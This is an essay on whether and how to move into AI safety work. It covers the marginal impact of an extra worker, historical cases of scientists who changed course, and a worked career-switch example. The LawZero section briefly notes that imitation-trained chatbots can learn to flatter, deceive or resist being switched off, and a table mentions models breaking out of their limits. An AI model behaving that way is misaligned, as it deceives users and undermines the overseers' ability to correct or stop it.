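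The effect of Ana's decision also depends on what Ben does next, which the simple version leaves out. If he takes another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, and does 7 units of good there, Ana's decision adds 9 units. If she would otherwise have done 3 units of good as a teacher, the net gain is 6. But if Ben goes to work on something that does 5 units of harm, her decision makes things worse by 3 units, before subtracting the good she would have done as a teacher.

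In practice Ben may displace someone too, who then displaces someone else. The chain ends when somebody leaves the field or fills a job that would have stayed vacant. The formula depends on how much the whole workforce grows as a result. In a 2015 article, *"Replaceability" isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, Todd put less emphasis on the simple version than the organisation had before. Employers often leave a skilled post empty if they can't find anyone good enough, and an extra qualified applicant can lead them to hire more people in total.

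How replaceable someone is therefore depends on the job. AI safety organisations struggle to find experienced research managers and heads of operations, so someone who can do either job may add nearly a whole worker to the workforce. Junior research posts and training places have many more applicants than openings. If a junior researcher adds only a fifth of a worker, the figure in the first row of the table falls from 1 in 208,000 to about 1 in a million.

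### When the formula misleads

A problem may be neglected because there is little anyone can do about it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that neglect is a good sign only when other people have bad reasons for neglecting the problem. Perpetual motion machines fail Hamming's test because there is no reasonable way to attack the problem, so hardly anyone works on them and one more person wouldn't help. Few researchers try to prevent ageing itself, partly because many scientists think it would be extremely hard.

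There are bad reasons for neglecting AI risk, including free riding. Future generations also can't vote or buy anything, so governments and markets have little incentive to protect them. But AI companies do have commercial reasons to stop their systems from misbehaving, so some useful work happens inside ordinary product teams and isn't included in counts of dedicated safety workers. In the 80,000 Hours framework, this indirect effort should lower the tractability score, because doubling the number of dedicated workers would increase the useful effort by much less than double. Estimates that use the small headcount without this adjustment will overstate what one more person can do.

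How people define a problem can also exaggerate how neglected it is. Malaria looks more promising than global health as a whole because it is one of the best parts of global health. Similarly, someone could count only the few hundred people working on one technical question but multiply by the benefit of preventing every kind of AI catastrophe. The headcount and the benefit have to refer to the same problem. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the framework, argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight even by its own definitions.

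Returns may also rise before they fall. The Global Priorities Project, a research group linked to the Future of Humanity Institute, considered a problem that combines a large block of predictable work with a part of unknown difficulty. If the block takes 1,000 units of work, the first few hundred solve nothing by themselves. An inspection scheme for AI companies might be like this, because inspectors could achieve little until there were enough of them to cover every major company. 80,000 Hours thinks that rising returns are more common within organisations than across whole fields. If that is right, a newcomer could still do a lot of good by joining a team that is one person short.

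The effort might also do harm. A safety technique can make AI products more reliable and so speed up their development, and a badly designed law can push development to less careful companies. Suppose there is a 55% chance that doubling the workforce would cut the risk by one percentage point and a 45% chance that it would raise the risk by the same amount. The expected cut is then only 0.1 points, and one more person's expected contribution falls tenfold. If the two chances were reversed, the person would do more good by staying out.

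In 2026 the organisers of the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a panel of nine outside organisations to advise on proposed grants whose overall effect was in dispute, and asked it to review 30 to 35 of them. According to Manifund, the fund recommended 115 grants in its main round that year.

Finally, the formula describes an average worker, but workers differ. 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. If 30 of the 3,000 workers each achieved 100 times as much as any of the others, the other 2,970 would each contribute about half the average. A typical newcomer would then cut the risk by about 1 in 410,000, while a newcomer as productive as one of those 30 would cut it by about 1 in 4,100. People can rarely tell in advance which kind of worker they will be.

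Projects also differ in how much they achieve. In a dataset of health treatments that Todd describes, the best were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median, although the original analysis contained errors that overstated the top result. Nobody has comparable data for AI safety, so people can't look up the best project. Choosing a good one could matter more than whether the field has 3,000 workers or 10,000.

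### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that can do safety research could make an extra human less useful if they replace people, or more useful if their work requires people. 80,000 Hours cites estimates that companies might be able to run from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI that could replace a human engineer. If AI systems did as much safety work as 297,000 people, and that work were interchangeable with human work, the workforce would effectively be 300,000 and an extra human would cut the risk by 1 in 21 million.

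If AI instead made every safety researcher ten times as productive, an extra person would add the same value as before, assuming logarithmic returns. The newcomer would do ten times as much work, but so would everyone else, so the newcomer would still add one part in 3,000 to the total. The field would make more progress, although faster AI development could cancel some of it.

An extra person would be more valuable if AI systems did most of the work but couldn't be trusted without human checks. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack were in roughly this position, since they had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable. If progress depended on 300 people who could check such work, one more would add one part in 300 and cut the risk by about 1 in 21,000. Someone with no relevant expertise would add much less, because an AI system could probably do the same work.

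The effect of an extra year of work also depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous. If that happens in three years, 3,000 people will have done 9,000 person-years of safety work by then, and one extra person-year cuts the risk by 1 in 620,000. If it takes 15 years, they will have done 45,000 person-years, and an extra one cuts the risk by 1 in 3.1 million. These figures assume that doubling the total work has the same effect in both cases, although some research may be impossible to finish in three years.

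80,000 Hours thinks the chance of powerful AI arriving is unusually high between now and about 2030, and argues that people who can switch careers should do so soon. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, they can switch back. This argument is strongest for people who already have skills the field needs. Someone who needs four years of retraining might find that AI systems have taken over the work they trained for.

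## What has made people change course?

Few people seem to take up a catastrophic risk because they calculated what one more worker would add. Among the best-known people who have taken up such a risk, only Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker, compared problems that way for a living. The physicists Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat turned against an atomic bomb they had helped to bring about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Nicholas Carlini all worked on AI, or wanted to build it, before they began to worry about it.

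All seven are famous, and people use them as examples because they switched. Because of this selection bias, their cases can't show how often people switch. Much of the evidence also comes from their own recollections, in one case after 40 years. Their histories can still show what came before a change, how long it took and what they gave up.

### When the reason for the work disappears

In 1939 physicists didn't yet know whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, quotes Leo Szilard's recollection that Enrico Fermi gave it a 10% chance and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb first. According to *The Atomic Bomb*, a guide for history teachers, he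 wrote most of the letter that Albert Einstein sent that year to alert President Roosevelt. The letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, and Szilard became chief physicist at its Chicago laboratory.

By March 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and Szilard was preparing a memorandum for Roosevelt about the danger of a nuclear arms race. On 17 July, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, he and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They wrote that the danger of a German atomic attack was over and asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. A draft from two weeks earlier had asked him to rule out atomic bombs entirely in that phase of the war. In his cover letter of 4 July, Szilard told colleagues at other laboratories that they would have less excuse for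 silence than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis.

Neither Truman nor his Secretary of War saw the *Szilard Petition* before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to it. Government files contain two lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the lists' contents alongside the petition, infers from the lists themselves that officials probably used them to retaliate. The FBI was already following Szilard, according to *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings*, an article on an antiwar website. After the war, Szilard moved into biology and campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established in 1946. In 1962 he founded the Council for a Livable World, which still raises money for candidates who favour arms control.

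Rotblat, who came from Poland, joined the project for much the same reason. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes him recalling how he convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to stop Germany from using one. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes what challenged that belief. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. The physicist Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, sometimes stayed to talk about his fear of an arms race.

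Rotblat didn't leave then. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he was very unhappy about the work but thought the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Before Rotblat left, intelligence officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could show that much of it was invented, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going. The cover story was that he was worried about his wife, who had stayed behind in Poland. She died during the war without his seeing her again, according to an obituary in Portside. A box of all his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

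Rotblat spent the rest of his academic career on medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. As Holdren notes in *Retrospective*, he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His resignation did not stop the bomb, which his former colleagues tested less than seven months later. Any influence he had came from the 60 years of campaigning that followed.

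Both men already knew that atomic bombs were dangerous. They had accepted the danger because of Germany, and once Germany was out of the race, they no longer had a reason to accept it. Some people who work at AI companies have a similar reason, because they think a less careful rival would otherwise develop the technology first. They could ask themselves now what evidence would show that this reason no longer holds.

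### Persuasion by argument

Yudkowsky changed his mind without any new event or invention. In the late 1990s he wanted to build an AI more intelligent than people as soon as possible, and in 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for that purpose. By 2001 he accepted that someone would have to make such an AI friendly to humans, but he didn't slow down. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he describes his younger self responding to each objection by "finding new justifications for just the same plan".

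In late 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that they would have been lethal if anyone had managed to build them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he gives two reasons why this took him so long. The first is that he had admitted that the future could go wrong but had never felt it. The second is that people in the field respected someone who was ready to write code, and if you told them you weren't ready, "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon".

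Eliezer Yudkowsky was 23 when he changed course and had no established career to lose, so the change mainly hurt his pride and his standing among people who wanted to build AI. He spent the next two decades working on the theory of safe AI and writing essays that brought other people into the field. By 2024 his institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had decided that its technical research was unlikely to succeed in time, and it turned to campaigning. In 2025 he co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The change gave him a large audience, but he hasn't solved the problem he took up.

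Karnofsky took longer to persuade and left a better record. He had worked at a hedge fund before 2007, when he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence. In 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute and advised against giving it money. He argued, among other things, that developers could build AI as a tool that answers questions, which would be safer than an agent that acts. A transcript from October 2013, Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, shows him still asking basic questions. Yudkowsky told him that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". Karnofsky wanted more detail and asked, "Who's doing what?"

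In 2016 Holden Karnofsky listed the risks of advanced AI among three subjects on which he had changed his mind, and gave some of the credit to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he then led, made AI risk a priority the same year. Because he had published his objections before he changed his mind, there is a written record of his earlier view, whereas for Yudkowsky and Rotblat we have to rely on their memories of what they used to think.

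Karnofsky kept his job when he changed his mind, because he could redirect the organisation he already ran. That organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, has become the main philanthropic funder of AI safety, so his change of mind probably moved more money than anyone else's. He later gave up running it to work on AI risk himself, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, which is relevant when weighing his current views about AI companies.

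### Seeing what the machines could do

Hinton had heard the argument long before he acted on it. The *New Yorker* reported an exchange at a meeting in 2015 in which he said he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He didn't expect AI to match people before 2070.

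In early 2023 Hinton decided that machines could surpass human intelligence far sooner than he had thought. Language models had begun to do things he hadn't expected, such as explaining why a joke was funny. He had also come to think that digital machines have an advantage over brains. Bengio summarises this argument, which Hinton made in a talk that May. Copies of a digital model can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can, since speech carries only about 39 bits per second. So a machine given only the principles of human intelligence would still be more capable than any human.

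Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years there, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it affected the company. He was 75 and said it was time to retire anyway, so he gave up little by leaving. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with the usual excuse, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", which either of Parfit's two gunmen could also say. Later that month he and Bengio were the lead signatories of the statement on extinction, according to the newsletter Obsolete. In 2024 he won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, and he has used the attention to keep warning people. It is hard to say how much this has changed what companies or governments do.

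Bengio has written the fullest account of resisting the idea that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. He read that argument in 2019 in a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He says he understood it intellectually but hadn't digested what it meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, was glad that other people studied safety, and carried on trying to give AI systems the ability to reason.

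When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures. He found some, but within a month or two its command of language had struck him more than its mistakes had. For over two years he had also been working on a method that he thought might supply the reasoning such systems lacked. He considered both developments and cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

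Bengio (2026) gives a more dramatic account in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to staff at those companies. He says he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. When ChatGPT came out, he writes, he felt as though he had no choice and decided to devote his life to reducing the risks. His August 2023 account describes a slower change with more second thoughts, and it is probably more accurate because he wrote it within months of the events.

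Both accounts mention Bengio's family. In 2023 he wrote that his 20-month-old grandchild was very much on his mind. But the child was almost a year old when ChatGPT came out, and Bengio had not been worried enough to change his work before then. His family seems to have made the danger matter more to him once he believed it was real.

### LawZero

The open letter didn't lead to a pause. In spring 2024, Bengio began the work that became LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in June 2025, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). LawZero is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate which statements are true and to have no goals of its own. Companies train most chatbots partly to imitate people, which can also teach them to flatter, deceive or resist being switched off. Scientist AI's first practical use would be as a guardrail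 on another company's model.

LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year, but it hadn't settled on a product. It started with US$30 million from donors. A grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, according to LawZero's announcement (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) says the money will help to pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada.

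Nobody yet knows whether Scientist AI will work when supervising systems as capable as the leading models. Even if it does, companies would have to use it. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, told Patriquin that his staff would open champagne if rival models became so safe that nobody bought theirs. Bengio was able to raise the money, which most researchers couldn't have done, because he is the most-cited computer scientist in the world. He earned that position through the research he now worries about.

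### A message to a less worried past self

Carlini is known for finding ways to attack AI systems. According to *fun toys* (2026), an essay about him, he thought for years that language models were "fun toys" with no practical use. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner to discuss the dangers of GPT-2, an early language model. Carlini writes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) that he went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no harm, but he now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons". In his view, the model was harmless only because it was incompetent, and the people at the dinner who worried about later models had a point.

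Using the models seems to have changed Carlini's mind. In *How I Use "AI"*, quoted in Willison (2024), he wrote that he had spent at least a few hours a week with them for a year, and that they kept succeeding at harder tasks. By March 2025 he thought they might do most economically useful mental work better than experts within three to five years, or might improve only in ordinary ways. Carlini addresses his essay to the person he was five years earlier. It deals mostly with automated fraud, surveillance, job losses and the concentration of power. He considers extinction less likely than any of these, and thinks people will take it more seriously if they first accept dangers that sound less like science fiction.

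That same month he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) attributes the move to DeepMind having made it too hard to publish security research, rather than to his new worries. He spent several months choosing between Anthropic, a new nonprofit and a university. He chose Anthropic because it would let him influence models before their release, suited his strengths as a programmer, and was the easiest choice to reverse, and he promised to stay only a year.

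Carlini's research focus changed more gradually. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) says that two or three years earlier he spent almost all his time on established problems in AI model security. By November 2025 he was spending about half of it on risks he would once have called science fiction, such as AI systems that carry out cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon. He was still at Anthropic in 2026, when Willison mentioned reports that he was meeting officials at the US Commerce Department. Carlini acknowledges that he gains financially if language models succeed.

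### How long it took and what it cost

The table shows the date by which each person had clearly encountered the concern that later moved them, and the date they first did something substantial about it. The dates are approximate, especially for Carlini, who changed his research gradually.

| Person | Had met the worry by | Acted on it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard | March 1945 | July 1945 | 4 months |
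| Rotblat | March 1944 | December 1944 | 9 months |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Late 2002 | 1–2 years |
| Karnofsky | 2012 | 2016 | 4 years |
| Bengio | 2019 | March 2023 | About 4 years |
| Carlini | 2019 | 2025 at the latest | Up to 6 years |
| Hinton | 2015 | May 2023 | More than 7 years |

The three people with established careers in AI all met the argument years before they acted, and all three changed course when AI turned out to be more capable than they had expected. The argument still mattered. Bengio already knew why a very capable system might be dangerous, so when ChatGPT surprised him, he only had to change his view of when such a system might arrive. Hundreds of millions of other people have used ChatGPT without concluding that it threatens humanity.

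Yudkowsky and Karnofsky changed their minds before AI had produced anything impressive. Neither had built a career on AI research, so they may have found it easier to accept an argument that it was dangerous. Colleagues influenced Rotblat and Karnofsky mostly by supplying information and arguments. In his cover letter, Szilard put moral pressure on scientists at other laboratories, but the 69 people who signed the final petition with him all worked at the Chicago laboratory.

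To shorten the delay, Carlini suggests doing what he does, which is to write down in advance, as an if-then statement, what would change his mind. For example, someone might support the free release of AI models as long as those models can't easily help anyone make a weapon as harmful as a nuclear bomb. If a model could do that, the person would already have decided how to respond. Carlini says this helps keep him honest, though there is no evidence beyond his own experience that it works.

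None of the seven seems to have lost income or reputation for long. Szilard and Rotblat faced suspicion from the American authorities, which was frightening in wartime, but both went on to distinguished careers. Bengio described the pain of asking whether his life's work had done harm. Carlini acknowledged that being able to leave an excellent job was a privilege, and thought that people who have it should use it. Someone with a mortgage and no reputation can't assume they would lose as little by changing course.

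### People who knew the same things and stayed

Holdren describes Rotblat as the only scientist who left the bomb project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Some of his colleagues may not have known this in 1944, but all of them knew of Germany's surrender in May 1945, and they carried on. When Rotblat asked several of them why, the most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project weren't troubled by the moral question and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

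Some of those reasons are better than others. Saving lives by ending a war is a serious one, and even Szilard accepted in his petition that atomic attacks might be justified if Japan refused to surrender after the terms were made public. Curiosity is a much weaker reason, though it is close to the one Hinton gave in 2015.

Shane Legg, another researcher who took the danger seriously, argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete design would miss important things. He also thought solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on doing it first would probably lose the race. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind. His first point has held up fairly well, because much safety research now consists of experiments on real models. His second helps explain how someone can believe the warning and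 build the technology anyway.

Ben Goertzel, who was also trying to build human-level AI, read the same arguments and wasn't convinced. In a post quoted in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear logical argument for the conclusion. He accepted that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, but thought the institute was claiming much more than that. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has the expertise to understand what surprised them about ChatGPT, but he has consistently rejected the idea that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. So neither reading the argument nor seeing ChatGPT reliably changes experts' minds, and some of those who remained unconvinced had thought about the question carefully.

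Others may be worried and stay anyway. In an interview quoted by Bengio, Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. This is one former employee's impression. Prominent researchers often change jobs, but usually to do similar work. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that in one week in June, Noam Shazeer left Google DeepMind for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic.

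After Carlini gave a talk at a cryptography conference in 2025, a cryptographer in the audience who just wanted to work on mathematical proofs asked why he was trying to recruit people who hadn't caused the problem. Carlini admitted that he had no great counterargument. He was much less forgiving with researchers who build language models, and told them that fixing the problem was their job.

He also looked through the papers at that second conference. About 80% aimed to make language models better, and between 10% and 20% were related to safety, depending on how generously he counted. He found about the same split among the papers from 2024. By then Hinton and Bengio had been warning their colleagues for more than a year.

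## How does a career change work, and how often does it succeed?

Hinton and Bengio could choose what to do next because they were already famous. Most people who want to work on AI risk have to apply for a place, and most applications fail. MATS, a research fellowship and one of the main routes into technical AI safety work, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Someone with a mortgage needs a way to find out whether a move is realistic before giving up a salary.

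### Making the decision

A sensible method is to list the options, judge one's fit for each, test the best ones on a small scale, and decide by a fixed date, with a fallback in case the move fails. The steps that take little time or money come early because they can rule out an option before someone commits more to it.

Helen, an invented example, is a 38-year-old software engineer with 14 years' experience. She takes home $9,000 a month, spends $5,000, and has saved $60,000, so she could live for a year without pay. She lists five options: protecting AI models from theft, building software for a nonprofit that tests models, retraining as a researcher, moving into policy, and keeping her job while giving money.

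BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs free courses for people entering the field, advises them to start from a problem they want to solve rather than from open jobs. This helps people notice options they would otherwise miss. But Helen has a year's savings, so she also has to check that somebody would pay for the work.

Next she judges her personal fit, meaning how well she is likely to do in each job compared with the other people who might take it. An interesting job can be a bad fit. For its main track, which covers experimental research, MATS based 50% of an applicant's score on research skill, 35% on technical skill and 15% on soft skills. It also cut the research mark by 40% for applicants whose experience was distant from the work they wanted to do. If Helen scored 5 out of 10 for research, 9 for technical skill and 8 for soft skills, her total would be 5.9 after that cut. A recent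 graduate with directly relevant research experience and marks of 8, 6 and 6 would get 7. Helen would lose the place despite being the better engineer, so she moves research down her list.

Helen can test the other options without leaving her job. BlueDot Impact offers a free 90-minute introduction and longer courses that take 25 to 40 hours. She could spend 30 hours on a course, 20 on reading, 10 talking to people who do the jobs she is considering, and 40 on a project, such as fixing faults in a free tool for testing AI models. At eight hours a week, this would take about three months. 80,000 Hours says that about 100 hours of reading and talking to people is often enough to find a job. That looks optimistic given how many applicants employers now turn away, but 100 hours is a reasonable time to spend finding out whether to continue.

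A test is useful to Helen only if it could change her mind. She could borrow Carlini's habit of writing if-then statements and decide beforehand what result would make her continue. She might require that two of the ten people she talks to say they would interview someone with her record, and that she still wants to work on the project after the second weekend. Enjoying the course would be weaker evidence, because plenty of people enjoy learning about a subject but would dislike working on it.

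A fellowship such as MATS is a longer test. It lasts 12 weeks and pays $15,000, plus housing, meals and travel. If Helen got a place and her employer gave her unpaid leave, she would lose $27,000 in pay but receive $15,000 from the fellowship, and she wouldn't have to use her savings.

When the three months are over, Helen has to decide whether to apply for jobs, and whether to resign first. If she expects to need five months to find another ordinary software job, her savings leave her only seven months to look for one in AI safety. Applying while employed is slower but doesn't use her savings. BlueDot also gives grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people leaving a job to enter the field, and the smallest would cover four months of her spending.

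Suppose she applies for 12 posts and has a 5% chance at each. If the results were independent, she would have a 46% chance of at least one offer. But employers in a small field tend to want similar things. There might be a 50% chance that she is the kind of candidate they want. If she is, each application has a 10% chance of success, and if she isn't, none can succeed. Her average chance per application is still 5%, but her chance of at least one offer falls to 36%. After 12 rejections, the probability that she is the right kind of candidate would drop from 50% to 22%, and a thirteenth application would have about a 2% chance. She would then do better to ask for feedback, try a different kind of job or use her fallback than to send another 12 similar applications.

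Her fallback is to return to ordinary software work and give away part of her salary. This plan is safer if she keeps her skills current, since AI is changing software work too.

### The main kinds of work

80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists nine AI-focused career paths, including specialised ones such as AI hardware and China-related work. The table groups the most common kinds of work.

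| Work | What people do | Who tends to suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Run experiments on AI models and look for ways to make them safer | People with strong machine-learning skills who can pick good questions without much guidance |
| Security | Stop outsiders from stealing models and stop models from breaking out of their limits | Experienced security engineers |
| Policy and governance | Draft rules, brief officials, study how governments could control AI | People who know how government works and can explain technical subjects |
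| Operations and management | Run hiring, budgets, projects and teams | Experienced managers and organisers |
| Fieldbuilding | Recruit, train and advise other people | People who know the field well and can motivate others |
| Grantmaking | Decide which projects get money | Generalists who can spot the flaw in a proposal |
| Advocacy and communications | Campaign, write, make videos | Writers, campaigners and journalists |

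Research is the best-known option, but employers also advertise other kinds of work. Of 3,654 AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026, 43% called for research skills, 24% for policy, 21% for software engineering, 19% for operations and 19% for information security. Many called for more than one of these skills. The board leaves out jobs that employers fill privately, which probably include many of the senior ones.

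Researchers also do different jobs. In 2024, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* divided them into Connectors, who start new lines of research; Iterators, who run experiments on existing ones; and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. In late 2025, MATS's John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that employers still mostly wanted Iterators. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments.

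Teichman's interviewees said that the biggest gap among candidates for policy jobs was government experience. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how a rule gets made, and they can't learn much of this by reading. A civil servant with ten years in a transport ministry may therefore be closer to a job in AI policy than a programmer who has read widely on the subject.

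### Helping without changing jobs

Some people can't or shouldn't switch to working on AI risk. 80,000 Hours says they might lack the flexibility, be much better suited to another problem, or find the case for AI risk unconvincing. It suggests that people who can't switch yet give money, spread clear thinking about the issue, or prepare to switch later.

If Helen gave $10,000 a year, she would add about one part in 185,000 to the philanthropic money that Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026. One more full-time worker would add about one part in 3,000 to the workforce. These fractions aren't directly comparable, since the money pays for the workers, but they suggest that someone who can get a suitable job will usually add more by taking it than by donating, unless an equally good candidate would have taken it. Giving looks better for people who have very high incomes or whose skills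 the field can't use.

Volunteers can be less helpful than they expect. If an organisation is short of experienced staff, supervising an unpaid beginner takes up the time of the few it has. A volunteer who brings a finished piece of work, or an expert who advises for two hours a month, doesn't create this problem. Some people work four days a week at an ordinary job and spend the fifth on AI safety, much as Hamming set aside his Friday afternoons.

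People can also work on a major problem within their current profession. 80,000 Hours argues that many institutions are only now working out what powerful AI means for them, so lawyers, teachers and financial professionals who learn about the risks could have a great deal of influence. This prediction is plausible, but nobody has measured the results. For example, a hospital's head of IT can refuse to give an AI agent access to patient records until someone has tested it.

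The quickest thing a person can do is make themselves known to employers. 80,000 Hours used to collect short profiles through a survey that took as little as two minutes, and shared them with more than 100 potential employers and co-founders. It now collects them through accounts that people create on its website.

### Training first or moving now

Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that give a person more options later. The traditional advice is to build it early and use it afterwards. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, people who follow that advice could finish preparing after the most important decisions have been made.

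One cybersecurity worker had planned since 2015 to move into AI safety, but wanted to be established and have some money first. They resigned in autumn 2022, with a grant to retrain, and ChatGPT came out two months later. By the following year, employers were telling them that each vacancy attracted 400 to 700 applications. They thought moving even one year earlier would have made everything much easier.

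The growth of the AI safety field is also an argument for preparing. *How did the AI safety talent pipeline come to work so well* argues that much of the work done before modern language models may have achieved little directly, but it gave people skills, contacts and experience of running programmes. When AI began to attract wider attention in 2022, these people were ready to train the newcomers. However, they had built their career capital inside the field, so their example doesn't show that spending five years at a consultancy first would work as well.

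Whether to train before starting work depends on how soon dangerous AI is likely to arrive and how much the training would help. Suppose two years of training would double what a person achieves in each later year. If dangerous AI is ten years away, training first gives them the equivalent of 16 years' work instead of 10. If it is three years away, they get two years' worth instead of three. A year of work also matters more when fewer years remain. If its value is inversely proportional to the time available, and these are the only two possibilities, training first is better as long as the chance of the three-year case is below 64%. If training would raise the person's output by 50% instead of doubling it, the limit falls to 29%.

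So the decision depends on how much the training helps as well as on when AI becomes dangerous, and AI affects both. MATS's interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years. They also found that experienced engineers got more out of AI tools because they could spot bad AI-written code, which junior engineers often accepted and someone later had to rewrite. Spending two years learning to write routine code might therefore add very little to a person's output, while learning to manage a research team or draft legislation in that time could still double it.

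80,000 Hours advises people to move soon and switch back if powerful AI arrives late. This suits Helen, who has marketable skills and a profession to return to, but it is riskier for a second-year student who would have to leave without a degree. Readers have also complained that 80,000 Hours changes its recommendations too often. Todd replied that the best opportunities change with the situation, and that the organisation had been too slow to recommend AI more strongly after ChatGPT. Both points are fair, but someone planning a 40-year career around its advice should expect the advice to change again.

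Many people don't have to choose between training first and working on the problem now. A job in AI safety can build career capital faster than a degree, and a security job at a bank also prepares someone for one at an AI company. The choice is hardest for people with few relevant skills, because they gain the most from training and have the most to lose if it takes too long.

### What happens to people who get in

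MATS and BlueDot Impact report figures on what people did after training. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of early MATS alumni, and Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers nine fellowships, including MATS.

| Group | Reported result | How the figure was gathered |
|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni | About 80% work directly in AI safety or security | MATS states it in a call for applications |
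| Alumni of the first four MATS programmes | 78% were working, interning or doing independent research on AI alignment | Survey in 2024, answered by 72 people, or 46% of alumni |
| 647 alumni of nine fellowships | Around 80% work in AI safety | Clay used AI tools to extract data from LinkedIn profiles, then judged by eye |
| BlueDot graduates | 25% find "impactful roles" within six months | BlueDot's website, which gives no method |

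The three figures near 80% may all be too high, because people who have left a field are less likely to answer a survey about it or to mention an old fellowship on LinkedIn. The figures also don't independently confirm one another, since their samples overlap and a third of the people in Clay's dataset attended MATS.

Non-response alone could make a large difference. If the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in total, of whom 56 reported alignment work. The true share would be 36% if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and 90% if they had all stayed. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey can't narrow it down.

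The definitions are also generous. Utilistrutil's 78% includes interns and independent researchers, who may not have had a salary. In Clay's dataset, 11% of alumni went on to another fellowship, so some of those still in AI safety may have been training for it. High Impact Professionals, which advises experienced workers, recently removed a few career changes from its results because they had never happened.

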